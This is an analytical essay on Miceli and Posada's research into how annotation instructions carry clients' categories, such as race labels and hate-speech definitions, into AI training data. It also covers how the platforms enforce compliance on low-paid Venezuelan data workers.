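# Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada on the power of annotation instructions

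## The 2021 study and the documents behind it

Annotation instructions are documents that tell workers how to label the data from which AI systems learn. They list the labels and explain what each one means and when to use it. Miceli and Posada (2021), in *Wisdom for the Crowd*, argued that companies use these documents to impose their own worldview on workers and, through the workers' labels, on datasets. The paper is only a few pages long and describes unfinished research. A year later, Miceli and Posada built a much longer study on it.

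### Who makes the labels

A computer vision model is a program that recognises what an image shows, such as a pedestrian in a street scene. Such models usually learn from images that people have labelled. During training, the model makes a guess about each image. The training software compares the guess with the person's label, then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the next guess is closer. Developers set aside some labelled images to test the model afterwards. They treat the labels as correct in both training and testing, which is why the field calls them "ground truth". If annotators have marked every ambulance as an ordinary car, the model learns to do the same, and a test against labels from the same annotators will not reveal the error.

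People produce these labels mostly "by hand", a job that Welinder, Branson and colleagues called "delicate, expensive, and tedious" in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (2010). In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang distinguished two main tasks in this work. In segmenting, an annotator separates the objects in a picture, often by tracing an outline around each. In labelling, the annotator names each object and sometimes adds keywords or attributes.

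The client (research papers often say "requester") is the company or laboratory that orders the labels. Many clients pass the work on to data workers, people who collect, label or check data for pay, through either a platform or an outsourcing firm. A platform is a website that splits the work into small tasks, gives them to people in many places, pays by the task and leaves most of the supervision to software. "The algorithm here is the manager," Posada said of this arrangement in Democracy Now!'s *Platform Extractivism* (2026). An outsourcing firm takes on whole projects and has managers, team leaders and quality checkers. Firms charge more per piece, but *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022), the long follow-up to the workshop paper, reports that many clients accept the higher price because they expect better data. Data work now also includes rating chatbots. La Nación's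 *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* (2026) described a study of 35 Europeans who score a chatbot's answers on Scale AI's platform Outlier.

On a platform, the instruction document is often the only information a worker gets about what the client wants. Its core is a taxonomy, the set of categories and labels that the task allows. It usually also includes definitions, examples and counterexamples, and some documents add warnings about bans and lost pay. On the platforms Miceli and Posada studied, taxonomies ranged from two labels to several dozen.

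Instruction documents can also be very short. For a facial recognition project in 2019, a Bulgarian client emailed annotators in Sofia two steps, which Miceli and colleagues reproduced. The annotators were to draw a box around every face, then label each face by sex (two options), age band and ethnicity. The ethnicity list read "Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino, Afroamerican". The client didn't explain how to tell from a photograph which of the seven applied.

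### The 2020 study

Milagros Miceli is a sociologist and computer scientist who studies how people produce ground-truth data. She leads a research group on data, algorithmic systems and ethics, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's profile *Dr. Milagros Miceli*. Julian Posada, a sociologist and information scientist at Yale, studies the people who do outsourced data work, according to Just Tech's profile *Julian Posada*. He was at the University of Toronto when the two wrote their paper. In *Data Work and Platform Extractivism*, Posada (2026) traced his recent book on Venezuelan data workers to his doctoral research there.

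The argument about instructions starts with a 2020 study by Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang. Most earlier research on bad labels had looked for the cause in annotators' personal prejudices. Miceli and colleagues asked instead who decides what the right label is. In mid-2019 they spent several weeks at two annotation companies. The one in Buenos Aires employed around 200 data workers, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods. The one in Sofia had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East. The researchers conducted 24 interviews in total, including some with managers of larger annotation companies in Iraq, Kenya and India and with staff of a Berlin company that buys labelled images.

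They interpret this material using the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's concept of symbolic power, which they summarize as "the authority to impose meanings that will appear as legitimate" and as part of the natural order. This power works only if people both accept the authority and overlook that the classification is arbitrary, meaning that someone chose it over other possible classifications to suit their own interests.

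The study has evidence for both parts of the claim. At the Buenos Aires company, questions about a label went from annotator to reviewer, team leader, quality analyst and then the client. One reviewer, Elisabeth, recalled being certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it. She concluded that "I had been wrong all along". In Sofia, the annotator who managed the face project could not see why the researchers thought it hard to judge from a photo whether someone was over 65. He said "Everything is clear!" as he zoomed in on the skin around the eyes.

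In the most telling case, the client gave no categories at all. A large company that was considering a contract asked the Buenos Aires team to sort the vehicles entering a petrol station into categories the team devised itself. The team still tried "to guess what the client would value the most", according to its quality analyst. Miceli and colleagues took this as a sign that the client's authority influences the work even without an instruction. But the job was also a trial against competitors, and any bidder would try to please the customer.

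They concluded from all this that company hierarchy and client demands shape labels profoundly, and that a focus on annotators' personal bias misses this influence. The conclusion is plausible, but it is an interpretation of interviews and observations. They did not compare the labels that the same people produce under different instructions, so they cannot tell how much of a label comes from the hierarchy and how much from the annotator. Their choice of sites also matters, because they picked companies with traditional management on the assumption that a clear hierarchy would make labelling decisions easier to trace. Interviews also cannot distinguish an annotator who has absorbed somebody else's categories from one who simply agrees with them, since both may find the labels obvious.

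The authors proposed further research on platforms, where no team leader conveys the client's wishes to the worker, so workers rely far more on the written document.

### "Wisdom for the Crowd"

Miceli and Posada studied the question at three platforms in Venezuela and one outsourcing firm in Argentina. They presented the first results in June 2021 at *Beyond Fairness*, a workshop at CVPR, one of the main computer vision conferences. The organisers asked for four-page abstracts, accepted both current and already published work, and put the papers online as "non-archival reports" without printing proceedings.

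Miceli and Posada asked how clients instruct annotators on ground-truth labels, what unstated discourses the instructions contain, and what management practices go with those discourses. They quote a definition of discourse as a set of connected texts, together with the ways people write, spread and receive them, that "brings an object into being". More simply, a discourse is a shared way of speaking and knowing that settles what counts as real. The paper uses the term "discursive power" in its subtitle but does not define it. In 2022 Miceli and Posada, drawing on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, explained it as the power to define people and to produce truth through discourse, so that a definition passes as plain fact. This differs somewhat from Bourdieu's symbolic power, which belongs mostly to those with money and standing, whereas discursive power in Foucault's sense operates through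 everyone who uses the categories, including annotators.

To find discourses in the documents, the authors used critical discourse analysis, a way of reading texts for the assumptions that they take for granted. It has three levels, and the Sofia face instruction from 2019 can illustrate them:

- **Text:** the content, structure and meaning of the document. Here that means seven ethnicity labels with no definitions and no option for "unclear".
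- **Discursive practice:** the form in which people communicate the content. The client wrote an email, and a manager passed it down to the annotators.
- **Social practice:** the circumstances in which people write and carry out the instruction. Refugees on piece rates did the labelling for a company that wanted a product for mobile phones.

Miceli and Posada had by then also conducted 27 in-depth interviews with annotators and with computer vision practitioners on the client side. They compared the interviews with the documents as they went, partly to learn about unwritten pressures. They agreed with the other side of the debate that instructions leave less room for annotators' own biases, but argued that the client's assumptions take their place.

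Discourse analysis reveals such assumptions well, but it is less useful for judging how much they matter, since every list of categories leaves something out and every document reflects some worldview.

The title plays on "the wisdom of crowds", the idea that the pooled judgement of many different people deciding independently is often better than that of any one of them. The standard example is the statistician Francis Galton's 1907 analysis of a competition to guess the weight of a slaughtered ox. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's worksheets, corrected several errors and found that the mean of the 787 guesses was 1,197 pounds, exactly what the ox weighed. Dataset builders borrowed the principle. Because some annotators are unreliable, dataset builders often collect several labels for each image and use the majority label, a practice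 that Welinder and colleagues called "the common wisdom". Miceli and Posada reverse the direction by changing "of" to "for". In their account, clients tell the crowd how to see the data instead of asking what it sees.

That contrast is slightly overstated, because the visitors to the cattle show did not choose their question either. The organisers set it and used a scale to find the answer. Welinder and colleagues also gave their annotators a description and sample photos before asking 40 people per picture whether it showed an indigo bunting. Pooling judgements has always meant fixing the question and leaving the answer open. This does little harm with birds, because a bird's species does not depend on the wording of the form. But no comparable fact determines which of seven listed ethnicities a person belongs to, so whoever writes the list has already decided much of the answer. The paper's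 argument is strongest for labels of that kind, so it matters how many of the documents contain them.

### The 210 documents

Miceli and Posada listed their documents by source. The shares in the last column follow from their counts.

| Source | Content | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourcing firm, Argentina | Various | 6 | 2.9% |
| Platform | Content moderation | 32 | 15.2% |
| Platform | Self-driving cars | 152 | 72.4% |
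| Platform | Search engines | 20 | 9.5% |

One platform supplied 152 of the 210 documents, almost three quarters, so a pattern that appears in most of the corpus may only be a pattern in that platform's driving tasks. Those 152 documents are also not independent cases, since a single client can issue many documents and the authors later noted different versions of the same task. The firm supplied six documents, which are too few to compare how firms and platforms write instructions. On that point, the argument has to rest on the interviews and on what the researchers saw at the firm.

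The number of documents about faces is unclear. Miceli and Posada wrote that most of the documents concern "facial recognition systems, autonomous vehicles, and scene understanding", but their table has no row for faces. The rows may give each source's main business, with face tasks mixed in. If the driving platform supplied only driving tasks, at most 58 documents can deal with faces, and the true number is probably much lower.

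It is also unclear how much of the corpus Miceli and Posada had analysed by then. They called their findings "preliminary". In the introduction they based the research on an analysis of the 210 documents, but in the method section they wrote that they "plan to evaluate" them. The dates fit the method section better, since submissions to the workshop closed on 2 April 2021 and the fieldwork in Venezuela ran until June. The full study of 2022 has the same 210 documents but 55 interviews, so they had apparently finished collecting documents but still had much of the other work to do.

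How the researchers obtained the documents became clear only in 2022. The platforms gave no support, so Miceli and Posada signed up as workers and completed tasks. They then asked the moderators of popular Facebook and Discord groups for permission to post a call for participants, and the workers who answered led them to others. They asked these workers to share information about the instructions they had received, and searched the internet for more. The Argentine firm gave them access after they signed a non-disclosure agreement, which bars them from naming its clients or revealing some details of the clients' models.

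Miceli and Posada could not draw a random sample, because no outsider has a list of all the instructions in circulation, so they studied the documents they could get. Workers in online groups may be more likely to keep and share instructions that confused them than ones that gave no trouble. One interviewee also reported that her platform restricts which jobs it offers in Venezuela, so instructions for other countries may look different. Miceli and Posada acknowledged the risk of bias and tried to reduce it by comparing their results with similar studies and with the workers at the firm. These comparisons make the patterns more believable but cannot establish how common they are. When Miceli and Posada write "most instructions", they are describing their own collection, which is limited evidence about the industry.

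Miceli and Posada also analysed guides that workers, not clients, had written in Spanish to help colleagues through difficult tasks. They do not specify whether these guides count among the 210. The guides are good evidence of how workers understood a task, but establishing what a client wrote requires the original document.

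## How instructions carry a client's categories into the data

Dean (a code name), an engineer at a German computer vision company, told Miceli and Posada in an interview for their 2022 study that "noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines." Engineers normally use "noise" for random error in a measurement, but Dean meant any data that departs from the instructions. When the interviewer asked where the guidelines come from, he replied that "since the client is the king, we translate that business requirement" into a requirement for labels. He was apparently talking about his own company's customer, in which case the categories passed through two businesses before an annotator saw them.

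In one project at the Argentine outsourcing firm, a large e-commerce company wanted software that recognises fake identity documents. The firm's workers photographed their own documents and those of relatives, then changed the name, address or photo in some of the pictures. They labelled each picture "authentic" or "fake", outlined any part they had changed and recorded the kind of change, for example "headshot is fake". Nobody could reasonably dispute these labels, because the workers had made the fakes themselves. The client drafted its instructions with the firm's managers and team leaders, so clients do not always dictate them alone.

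All three platforms in the study displayed the labels from the instructions as a menu beside the image. Workers could neither change this list nor suggest a change, so an annotator who thought a category was missing still had to pick one of the others.

### Wording that settles the answer

Much of Miceli and Posada's evidence consists of extracts in which the client uses the wording to decide a question that might have seemed open. In the clearest cases, a client treats local categories as universal. One client told annotators to determine people's race from photographs for a facial recognition system, using six labels: "White", "African American", "Latinx or Hispanic", "Asian", "Indian" and "Ambiguous". They were to use the last "ONLY if you cannot identify the RACE". Many of the Latin American workers told the researchers that this kind of sorting made no sense to them. In Venezuela, "Latinx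 or Hispanic" covers almost everyone, whatever their skin colour, and a Black Venezuelan is not African American.

Some other examples are more trivial. One client used "foreign language" for any language other than English, so Spanish counted as foreign even for an annotator in Caracas. Another illustrated "mail truck" only with United States Postal Service vehicles. Yolima, a Venezuelan annotator, made most of her mistakes on parts of the bathroom, because what she called a shower had a different name in the taxonomy. She also did not know what the client would call a *lavadero*, the laundry sink common in Latin American homes.

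Other definitions reflect the client's commercial interest. A social media company asked workers whether a post was "building awareness". It meant giving information about a brand, product or other object, though many people associate the phrase with illness or injustice. Praise for a restaurant's karaoke and food counted, but "I'm eating in @restaurant" did not, because it gave too little information about the business.

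Most classification tasks on the platforms offered only two answers. In one, annotators chose between "Hate Speech" and "None". The client defined hate speech as discrimination, disparagement, negativity or violence based on a "protected attribute", or any reference to hate groups. An annotator who could not tell whether a writer was joking, or quoting an insult to condemn it, had no way to record the doubt. But in another task, called "Identify Racism", annotators could also answer that they were unable to judge.

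How a client defines a label can matter more than how many labels there are. In a task that sorted images into racist and not racist, Miceli and Posada came across a meme with cartoon figures in kippahs inside an oven. They considered it clearly antisemitic, but the client had told annotators not to count such content as racist, so a third label for doubtful cases would not have changed how it was classified.

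The client's real standard may also differ from the written one. Gonzalo, who labelled hateful posts, said the client would not regard a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, though the written definition of hate speech above seems to cover it. Gonzalo may have worked on a different task, or the client's expected answers may have been narrower than its instructions. If they were narrower, the instructions alone would give a false picture of how the data was labelled.

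Catch-all labels can be just as misleading. One task had the labels "Male", "Female" and "Other", and the client defined "Other" as "if there is no face in the box". "Other" was therefore for badly placed boxes, and an annotator who was unsure about a face still had to choose "Male" or "Female".

For a search engine, workers tagged queries that have several meanings. The client's example was "apple", which in the United States might mean the computer brand, the fruit or the music company. The client told workers to consider "only the dominant or common interpretations" unless they had a compelling reason not to. Miceli and Posada object that the dominant meaning in the United States may not be the dominant one in Latin America. That is true, but the client's example named the United States, and the American meaning is the right one for American users. The difficulty is that workers have to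 guess how people in another country use a word.

A rule for street scenes shows most directly how wording changes a label. The client first told annotators to use "pedestrian" for a person sitting on the ground, a bench or a ledge. It later told them to use "PEDESTRIAN LYING DOWN" for people lying on benches and for people lying or sitting on the ground. A person sitting on the ground therefore changed from "pedestrian" to "pedestrian lying down". Miceli and Posada conclude that the client had forgotten that some people lie or sleep in the street. This is plausible, though the update also shows that clients revise categories that don't work.

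In one case the client supplied no labels, so workers at the Argentine firm watched footage of a road and devised their own non-overlapping vehicle classes. The client wanted the names in "neutral Spanish", without Argentine idioms, and workers and managers often debated which names it would accept. This may be the petrol-station project from the 2020 study, since the researchers saw workers help create a taxonomy only once at this firm. The debates over names probably had little effect on the data, because the name of a vehicle class makes little difference to what a model learns as long as everyone uses it for the same vehicles.

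### What the authors infer

The extracts show what clients wrote, but the reasons are mostly Miceli and Posada's interpretation. They write that definitions based on US protected groups "suggest" that clients put legal risk first and neglect people whom US law does not protect, such as members of low castes or the poor. The hate speech instruction does refer to protected attributes, but the printed part of the race instruction does not, and they quote no client who gives legal risk as the reason. A company might also collect race labels to check whether its system makes more mistakes with some groups, and it would probably use a similar list. Miceli and Posada also report that the client in the "building awareness" task excluded both political and personal posts, but the passage they print excludes only personal ones.

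Miceli and Posada coded the documents for features such as binary classification and the use of a third label, but they report how common each feature is with words like "often", "several" and "repeatedly" instead of counts. They print eight numbered extracts from clients' instructions, five about labels and three with warnings to workers. Only one of the five concerns road scenes, although the driving platform supplied almost three quarters of the documents. The extracts show that these devices exist in the collection, but not whether any is typical. In their 2021 paper, Miceli and Posada also state that "most" instructions for racial labels follow US conventions, without saying how many such instructions they had.

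### Is specifying the same as imposing?

One objection is that Miceli and Posada describe an ordinary specification as if it were an act of domination. Every labelling task needs a convention, because if some annotators count a person on a bench as a pedestrian and others don't, the model learns from contradictory examples. Eva, a manager at a Bulgarian outsourcing firm, told the researchers that problems with labels usually come from different interpretations, so everyone has to understand the data in the same way. The client is also paying for its own product and is entitled to decide what that product should recognise.

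Miceli and Posada accept that instructions help people do the work, but they argue that instructions replace annotators' biases with the client's assumptions, which are sometimes racist or classist. They want taxonomies to draw on the experience of the people whom a system may affect, and they want workers to be able to question the categories. They argue that this would also benefit clients, because workers notice errors that clients miss. The researchers saw clients withdraw tasks, rewrite the instructions and order the work again, which takes time and money.

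This reply is convincing for race and hate speech. The person in the photograph is not a party to the contract, and the six labels have no more basis in independent fact than the seven in the Sofia email. A social media company may set its own rules, but if it applies a list derived from US law everywhere, it can miss insults based on caste. In such cases the client is both specifying a product and deciding how a system will treat other people.

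The reply is much weaker for ordinary road scenes. In 2021, Miceli and Posada objected that driving instructions included North American signs and animals that make little sense in Latin America. But a car for the North American market has to recognise what is on North American roads, and Venezuelan categories would make it less safe. The annotators need better explanations and pictures, not different categories. The objection would be stronger if the company sold the same system in Venezuela. People lying in the street are a harder case even in the car's home market, because they bear the risk if the client leaves them out of its categories.

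*Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also makes the broader claim that Western social categories reach data through the instructions given to annotators elsewhere. Most of the team worked at Google, which uses such labels itself. The paper is theoretical and cites the 2020 study by Miceli and her colleagues for this point, so it does not independently confirm the claim.

### Experiments on instructions

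Miceli and Posada did not test whether a different instruction would have produced different labels. Two studies from 2022 came closer to testing this. Both used language data and models that are tiny by today's standards.

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 benchmarks, which are standard datasets for testing language models. Paid workers had written questions or other short texts for them after reading instructions with a handful of examples. The researchers identified the most common word pattern in each benchmark's examples and searched for it in the finished data. On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of the examples and about 60% of the collected items. In a dataset about how long events last, all three examples began with "how long", and so did 87.6% of the workers' questions, although "what is the duration of" would have worked as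 well.

Some tasks may invite a certain phrasing even without examples, so Parmar and colleagues tested whether the examples caused the shared pattern. They asked graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples in the instructions. In the task about event length, "how long" appeared in 68% of questions written with examples and 38% of those written without. In the task about working out whom a passage refers to, "what is the name" appeared in 32% with examples and 8% without. The test had only ten participants, none of them ordinary platform workers, but the differences are large.

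The patterns also affected the models. When the researchers trained a small model only on items with the common pattern, it scored an average of 55.9 on test items with the pattern and 42.2 on those without it. The gap was smaller for a larger model, which scored 54.5 and 50. Training on all the data narrowed both gaps. A benchmark can therefore overstate a model's ability, because its test questions are based on the same few examples as the training questions.

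Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, compared seven versions of annotation instructions. They took 100 film-review sentences and 100 multiple-choice questions, gave workers the correct answer and asked them to mark the words that supported it. Three workers marked each item under each version. The workers had first passed a screening for careful work. The table gives the average share of words they marked.

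| Instruction | Film reviews | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mark words that support the answer | 36% | 32% |
| Mark words critical for predicting it | 29% | 43% |
| Mark parts that support the answer | 32% | 30% |
| Mark parts critical for predicting it | 38% | 36% |
| Mark words whose removal would lower your confidence | 21% | 20% |
| Parts that support the answer, with examples marking only key words | 36% | 33% |
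| Parts that support the answer, with examples marking whole phrases | 45% | 38% |

Small changes in vague wording had no consistent effect. Changing "support" to "critical" in the instruction about words lowered the share for reviews but raised it for questions. A precise rule about removing words produced the shortest markings in both datasets, and examples with whole phrases led to longer markings than examples with key words. On the reviews, workers also agreed most when given the precise rule, but most of the findings about agreement did not hold for the questions.

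Chiang and Lee then used the reviews to compare five programs that estimate which words a model relied on, and found that the wording of the instruction changed which program scored highest. They scored each program by its agreement with the workers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Integrated Gradient came first under the rule about removing words, with 0.47. Under the examples with whole phrases, it scored 0.34, behind two competitors at 0.41.

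Together, these studies provide causal evidence, which the document analysis lacks, that instructions can change the data and, through it, a model or the result of a test. But neither study involved social categories or tested whether a client's view of the world reaches a model. Examples shifted the data in both studies, but only Chiang and Lee tested precise rules and changes of phrasing. Instructions also leave room for individual judgement. *Who and What?* (2026) reports that differences between annotators under the same guidelines may come largely from how particular people respond to particular texts.

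### Instructions for rating chatbots

People who rate chatbots judge whole replies, so their instructions have to define what counts as a good or harmful answer. Blum (2025) described safety guidelines from Surge AI, a company that hires contractors to train other companies' language models. Futurism reported that Surge had last updated the guidelines in July 2024 and that they covered topics such as medical advice, violence and hate speech. Surge instructed contractors to mark claims that AI will take over the world as "Unrelated to Safety."

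Like the "Other" label for missing faces, this rule uses a leftover category for something that many people would classify differently. Le Bonniec, a critic quoted by Blum, saw in the rule a belief that technology solves everything. A more modest explanation is that "dangerous content" meant replies that could help someone cause harm, which would exclude a mere claim about the future of AI. It is also unclear whether the rule came from Surge or from one of its clients.

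A commercial aim is clearer in the rules for contractors on Google and Meta projects, who flagged replies that sounded "preachy". According to *Is your chatbot judging you?* (2025), the companies hoped friendlier chatbots would increase engagement. As with "building awareness", a business goal shaped what counted as a good example.

OpenAI's instructions for rating ChatGPT give the worker far more room than a menu with two labels, because they ask for a written critique. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, used leaked documents to describe how hundreds of contractors read users' real conversations, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and criticise several possible replies. One guide defines an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, helps accurately and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". People in different countries may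 disagree about how much warmth is appropriate, so the rater still has to guess a norm, much like the worker looking for the "dominant" meaning of a search.

The contractors also steer ChatGPT away from flattery and from presenting itself as human. Cox links the concern about flattery to lawsuits alleging that an earlier model contributed to suicides. Legal risk may be one motive, as Miceli and Posada suspected with protected groups, but a company could want less flattery simply because flattery makes answers less reliable.

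OpenAI publishes general rules for its models' behaviour in its *Model Spec* (2025), invites public discussion of them and lets anyone reuse the text. The guides that Cox described became public through a leak, so outsiders had no comparable chance to question the definitions the raters were using.

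## How workers are brought to follow the instructions

An instruction binds workers only if someone checks that they follow it and can penalise them if they don't. Software did most of the checking on the three Venezuelan platforms, which Miceli and Posada call Tasksource, Workerhub and Clickrating, while managers and reviewers did it at the Argentine outsourcing firm.

### Warnings, scores and bans

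Some instruction documents on the platforms contained open threats. One client demanded accurate responses and added, "Otherwise you will be banned." Another told workers "we value your individual opinion" and suggested a break for anyone too tired to work well, but then warned that it would ban people who gave low-quality answers and would not pay them. This threat would have discouraged most workers from giving their own opinions.

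In one task for self-driving cars, workers also bore the risk of bad recordings. These cars often carry lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and records the surroundings as a cloud of points. In some recordings the points for a wall or a parked car drift, which makes the data useless. Before starting, workers had to check the whole scene and cancel the task if the drift made any object at least 0.3 metres larger than normal. They were warned that they would not be paid if they missed the fault. The writer of this warning referred to "the customer", so it probably came from the platform, not the client.

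Tasksource also trained its workers in unpaid, week-long online courses that it called "boot camps". Cecilia, who took one, recalled being advised "to think like a machine and not like a human". The trainers told her that if she labelled a police car as a regular car, a self-driving car could learn the mistake and crash, and that the fault would be hers. One mislabelled image would hardly cause a crash, and the developers who test the car are at least as responsible. Miceli and Posada similarly write that this training shifts the blame for failures onto workers.

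While they worked, people on Tasksource and Workerhub saw an accuracy score at the top of the screen, the percentage of their submitted tasks that the platform judged correct. Workerhub also displayed their earnings and the time they spent on each task. The fixed label menu beside the image kept them from entering an answer the client had not foreseen, and the score showed them how well their choices matched the expected ones.

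According to the 2022 study, all three platforms assess workers with the same three checks. The software gives a worker the same item again later and counts a different answer as "spam". It compares the worker's answers with existing labels and marks each mismatch as an error. It also compares them with other workers' answers and treats the most common answer as correct. A worker with an unusual but consistent reading of the instructions would pass the first check but could fail the other two. The evidence for the third check is weaker, because it comes from interviews and from earlier research on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform outside the study.

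Such a score measures how often a worker agrees with the client, but not why they disagree. Suppose a platform tests workers on 20 posts that the client has already labelled as hate speech or not hate speech. A worker who disagrees with three of the client's labels scores 85% and, if the platform requires 90%, loses access to the task. The worker may have recognised insults in those three posts that are familiar in their country but that the client missed. The score would be the same if they had clicked the wrong button three times. Luck also matters with so few posts. A worker who agrees with the client's labels 90% of the time in the long run would still fail about one such test in three.

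Clients also set their own tests. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), a study of clients' practices, found that clients rely on improvised qualification tasks that disregard workers' expertise, and that this harms data quality.

All the platform workers Miceli and Posada interviewed said the software often banned them from tasks. Some lost their whole account. Juan, who worked for Workerhub, found that he could not log in. His accuracy had been high, and he never learned why he was locked out. He did not ask in the platform's Discord channel because he believed that asking questions there also led to bans. He opened a second account with the same email address, worked for a week, and then lost that account and the week's pay. The study has only Juan's side, and the platform may have closed the second account because he already had one. But a worker who does not know what triggers a ban has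 good reason to avoid any answer that might look odd.

### Five annotators who give one answer

Comparing workers' answers with each other rewards them for giving the answer they expect from everyone else. This undermines the "wisdom of crowds", which depends on people making different mistakes that partly cancel out.

Take a task with two labels and a definite correct answer, and five annotators who each get it right 70% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are. The chances of exactly three, four and five correct answers add up as follows:

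10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

The group is therefore right about 84% of the time, although no member is right more than 70% of the time. If all five copy one rule that is right 70% of the time, the group stays at 70%, because they all make the same mistakes. They also agree on every item, so anyone who judges the labels by annotator agreement will think the labels are excellent.

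Shared rules can also help under this calculation. If the client's rule is right 90% of the time, five people who copy it do better than five who think for themselves. People without a rule also aren't fully independent, since five annotators from Caracas may all misread the same American slang. A client's rule is more likely to beat untrained guesses for road scenes than for hate speech.

### Managers at the Argentine firm

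At the Argentine firm, whose instructions contained no threats, the client for some projects emailed a PDF, which an area manager passed to a project manager, who put together a team. The team met for what a quality analyst called "criteria alignment", to make sure "we all think in the same way". Reviewers and team leaders then corrected the labels over several rounds.

A quality department turned the results into numbers. "We have metrics for everything," said Noah, a team leader, and the firm sometimes shared individual workers' scores with clients. The firm also recorded clients' changes to their instructions, so that it could prove in a dispute that it had produced the data as ordered. Some clients insisted on a monthly report that they did not open, according to Nati, an analyst in the quality department.

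Managers could also persuade workers, which the platforms' software did not do. In the project on fake identity documents, some workers were uneasy about being asked to photograph their own papers and those of relatives. One manager described having to convince them that nobody would misuse the pictures. The firm had signed a non-disclosure agreement, so the manager could say little about what the client planned to do with them. All the workers signed consent forms at their employer's request.

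Miceli and Posada write that workers' concerns go through managers and hardly ever reach the client. This seems to conflict with the 2020 study of the Buenos Aires company, in which questions about labels did reach the client. Managers may have passed on questions about what the client meant but not objections to what it wanted. The 2021 paper supports this reading, since it reports that workers could give feedback only on matters such as a faulty interface, not on ethical problems or better labels.

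People at the firm also complied for reasons other than fear. Most said that if an instruction was unclear, they would go by the client's opinion, because the client knows what system it is building and how it plans to sell it. That is a sensible reason for anyone who makes something to order. Miceli and Posada see it as a sign that the client's interest has shaped how the workers think. That may also be true, but the workers' answer fits both explanations.

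### Pay and dependence

A threat of lost work is more effective when people have few other ways to earn money. Inflation in Venezuela averaged 3,000% in 2020, and workers put the minimum wage in March 2021 at about one US dollar a month. The platforms paid in dollars, and the workers in the study earned $15 to $60 a week, about $20 on average. Even a poor week brought in many times the monthly minimum wage. Rodrigo left a job as an information technology consultant to work for Clickrating because he had no other way to earn dollars. Olivia, whose only income came from Tasksource, had diabetes, paid for her own insulin and could not risk going out to work during the pandemic.

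The platforms paid workers only once they had earned a minimum of $5 to $12. Anyone who fell short had to wait another week. The minimum was between a quarter and three fifths of average weekly earnings, and workers who were banned before they reached it lost the money. Miceli and Posada call this "institutionalized wage theft". The minimum also affects the labels, since a worker one dollar short of a payout has a strong reason not to test an unusual reading of the instructions.

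In 2019 the Argentine firm paid a regular salary equal to $1.70 an hour, then the legal minimum. Natalia, a project manager, said it preferred to turn down candidates who might find work elsewhere. The policy helped people whom other employers rejected, but it also gave the firm a staff with few alternatives. All the workers interviewed there were satisfied, and many were proud of having a desk job. Nati joined as an annotator after she and her mother, a cleaner, lost their jobs. "Now I have a desk, a future, and I feel appreciated," she said.

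Miceli and Posada conclude that poverty and dependence make workers obedient. The interviews show clearly that workers feared losing their income, but not how much this fear changed the labels, because the study has no comparison with well-paid annotators, who would probably also follow most instructions. The effect of need is easier to see in the tasks that people accepted. Workerhub asked for photos of workers and their families, including children, with each person's age and gender. These tasks paid a few dollars per file, compared with a few cents for collecting data from websites, and workers found them attractive despite the loss of privacy.

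### What workers still decide

Workers on the platforms met in Facebook, WhatsApp and Discord groups, where they recommended well-paid tasks and warned each other about unreliable clients. Yolima said members also warned of faults that made the software mark correct answers as wrong. Estefanía disliked tasks with pornographic content and did them only when friends in her groups recommended them. Miceli and Posada found their participants through such groups, so they cannot say how much help other workers had.

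The groups also wrote guides in Spanish. Most of the workers knew little English, but Tasksource and Clickrating gave instructions only in English, and Workerhub's automatic translations contained errors. The guides translated the labels and definitions, added examples and explained when to use each label. The writer of one guide to a hate-speech task promised the most important tips "to avoid being banned", and warned readers that the guide drew on personal experience and that they would have to practise.

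These guides protect workers' income, but they also make workers' answers more alike. Readers adopt one colleague's idea of what the software accepts, so any mistake in it spreads to all of them, as with the five annotators who copy one rule. Where the software treats the most common answer as correct, a popular guide could even create the standard it was written to predict. The label would then come from a worker's interpretation of what the client wants, and the client might never notice. Miceli and Posada did not compare labels from workers who used a guide with labels from workers who did not, so this remains a possibility.

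Workers at the Argentine firm had more success in bargaining. They organised to demand fixed salaries and benefits, and the firm made them permanent staff. In 2019 they were negotiating for a better health plan and the right to work from home. The firm allowed home working in 2020, probably in part because of the pandemic. In Kenya, the Data Labelers Association is working with government ministries and a human rights organisation to draft a code of conduct for employers covering fair pay, sick leave and maternity leave, according to WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*. Such gains could make it safer for workers to question an instruction, but they do not give workers a say over the categories.

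Clickrating came closest to asking for workers' views. Its tasks let workers comment on the results of a search engine or another system, and some comments were substantial. But the platform also timed the tasks and rewarded quick answers, and workers could not use the comments to change the list of labels.

### Where the instructions are silent

Clients can limit which labels workers may use, but they do not fully control which of those labels workers choose. For *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025) interviewed and observed freelancers and employees of outsourcing firms who collect and label images. They focused on labels for human identity, such as demographic groups and items of clothing. Workers' positionality, the standpoint that comes from their background and place in society, influenced both the images they collected and the labels they chose.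 When clients' instructions did not address these differences, the resulting data could contain unintended social biases.

In Sofia, annotators who received seven ethnicity labels without definitions had to use their own ideas of what a "Latino" or an "Indian" person looks like. Their labels reflected their own standpoint as well as the client's categories, which limits the claim that clients impose their view on the data. Short or vague instructions leave plenty of room for annotators' biases. Because Scheuerman and colleagues used interviews and observation, their study cannot settle whether clients or annotators influence the labels more.

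### What "accuracy" measures

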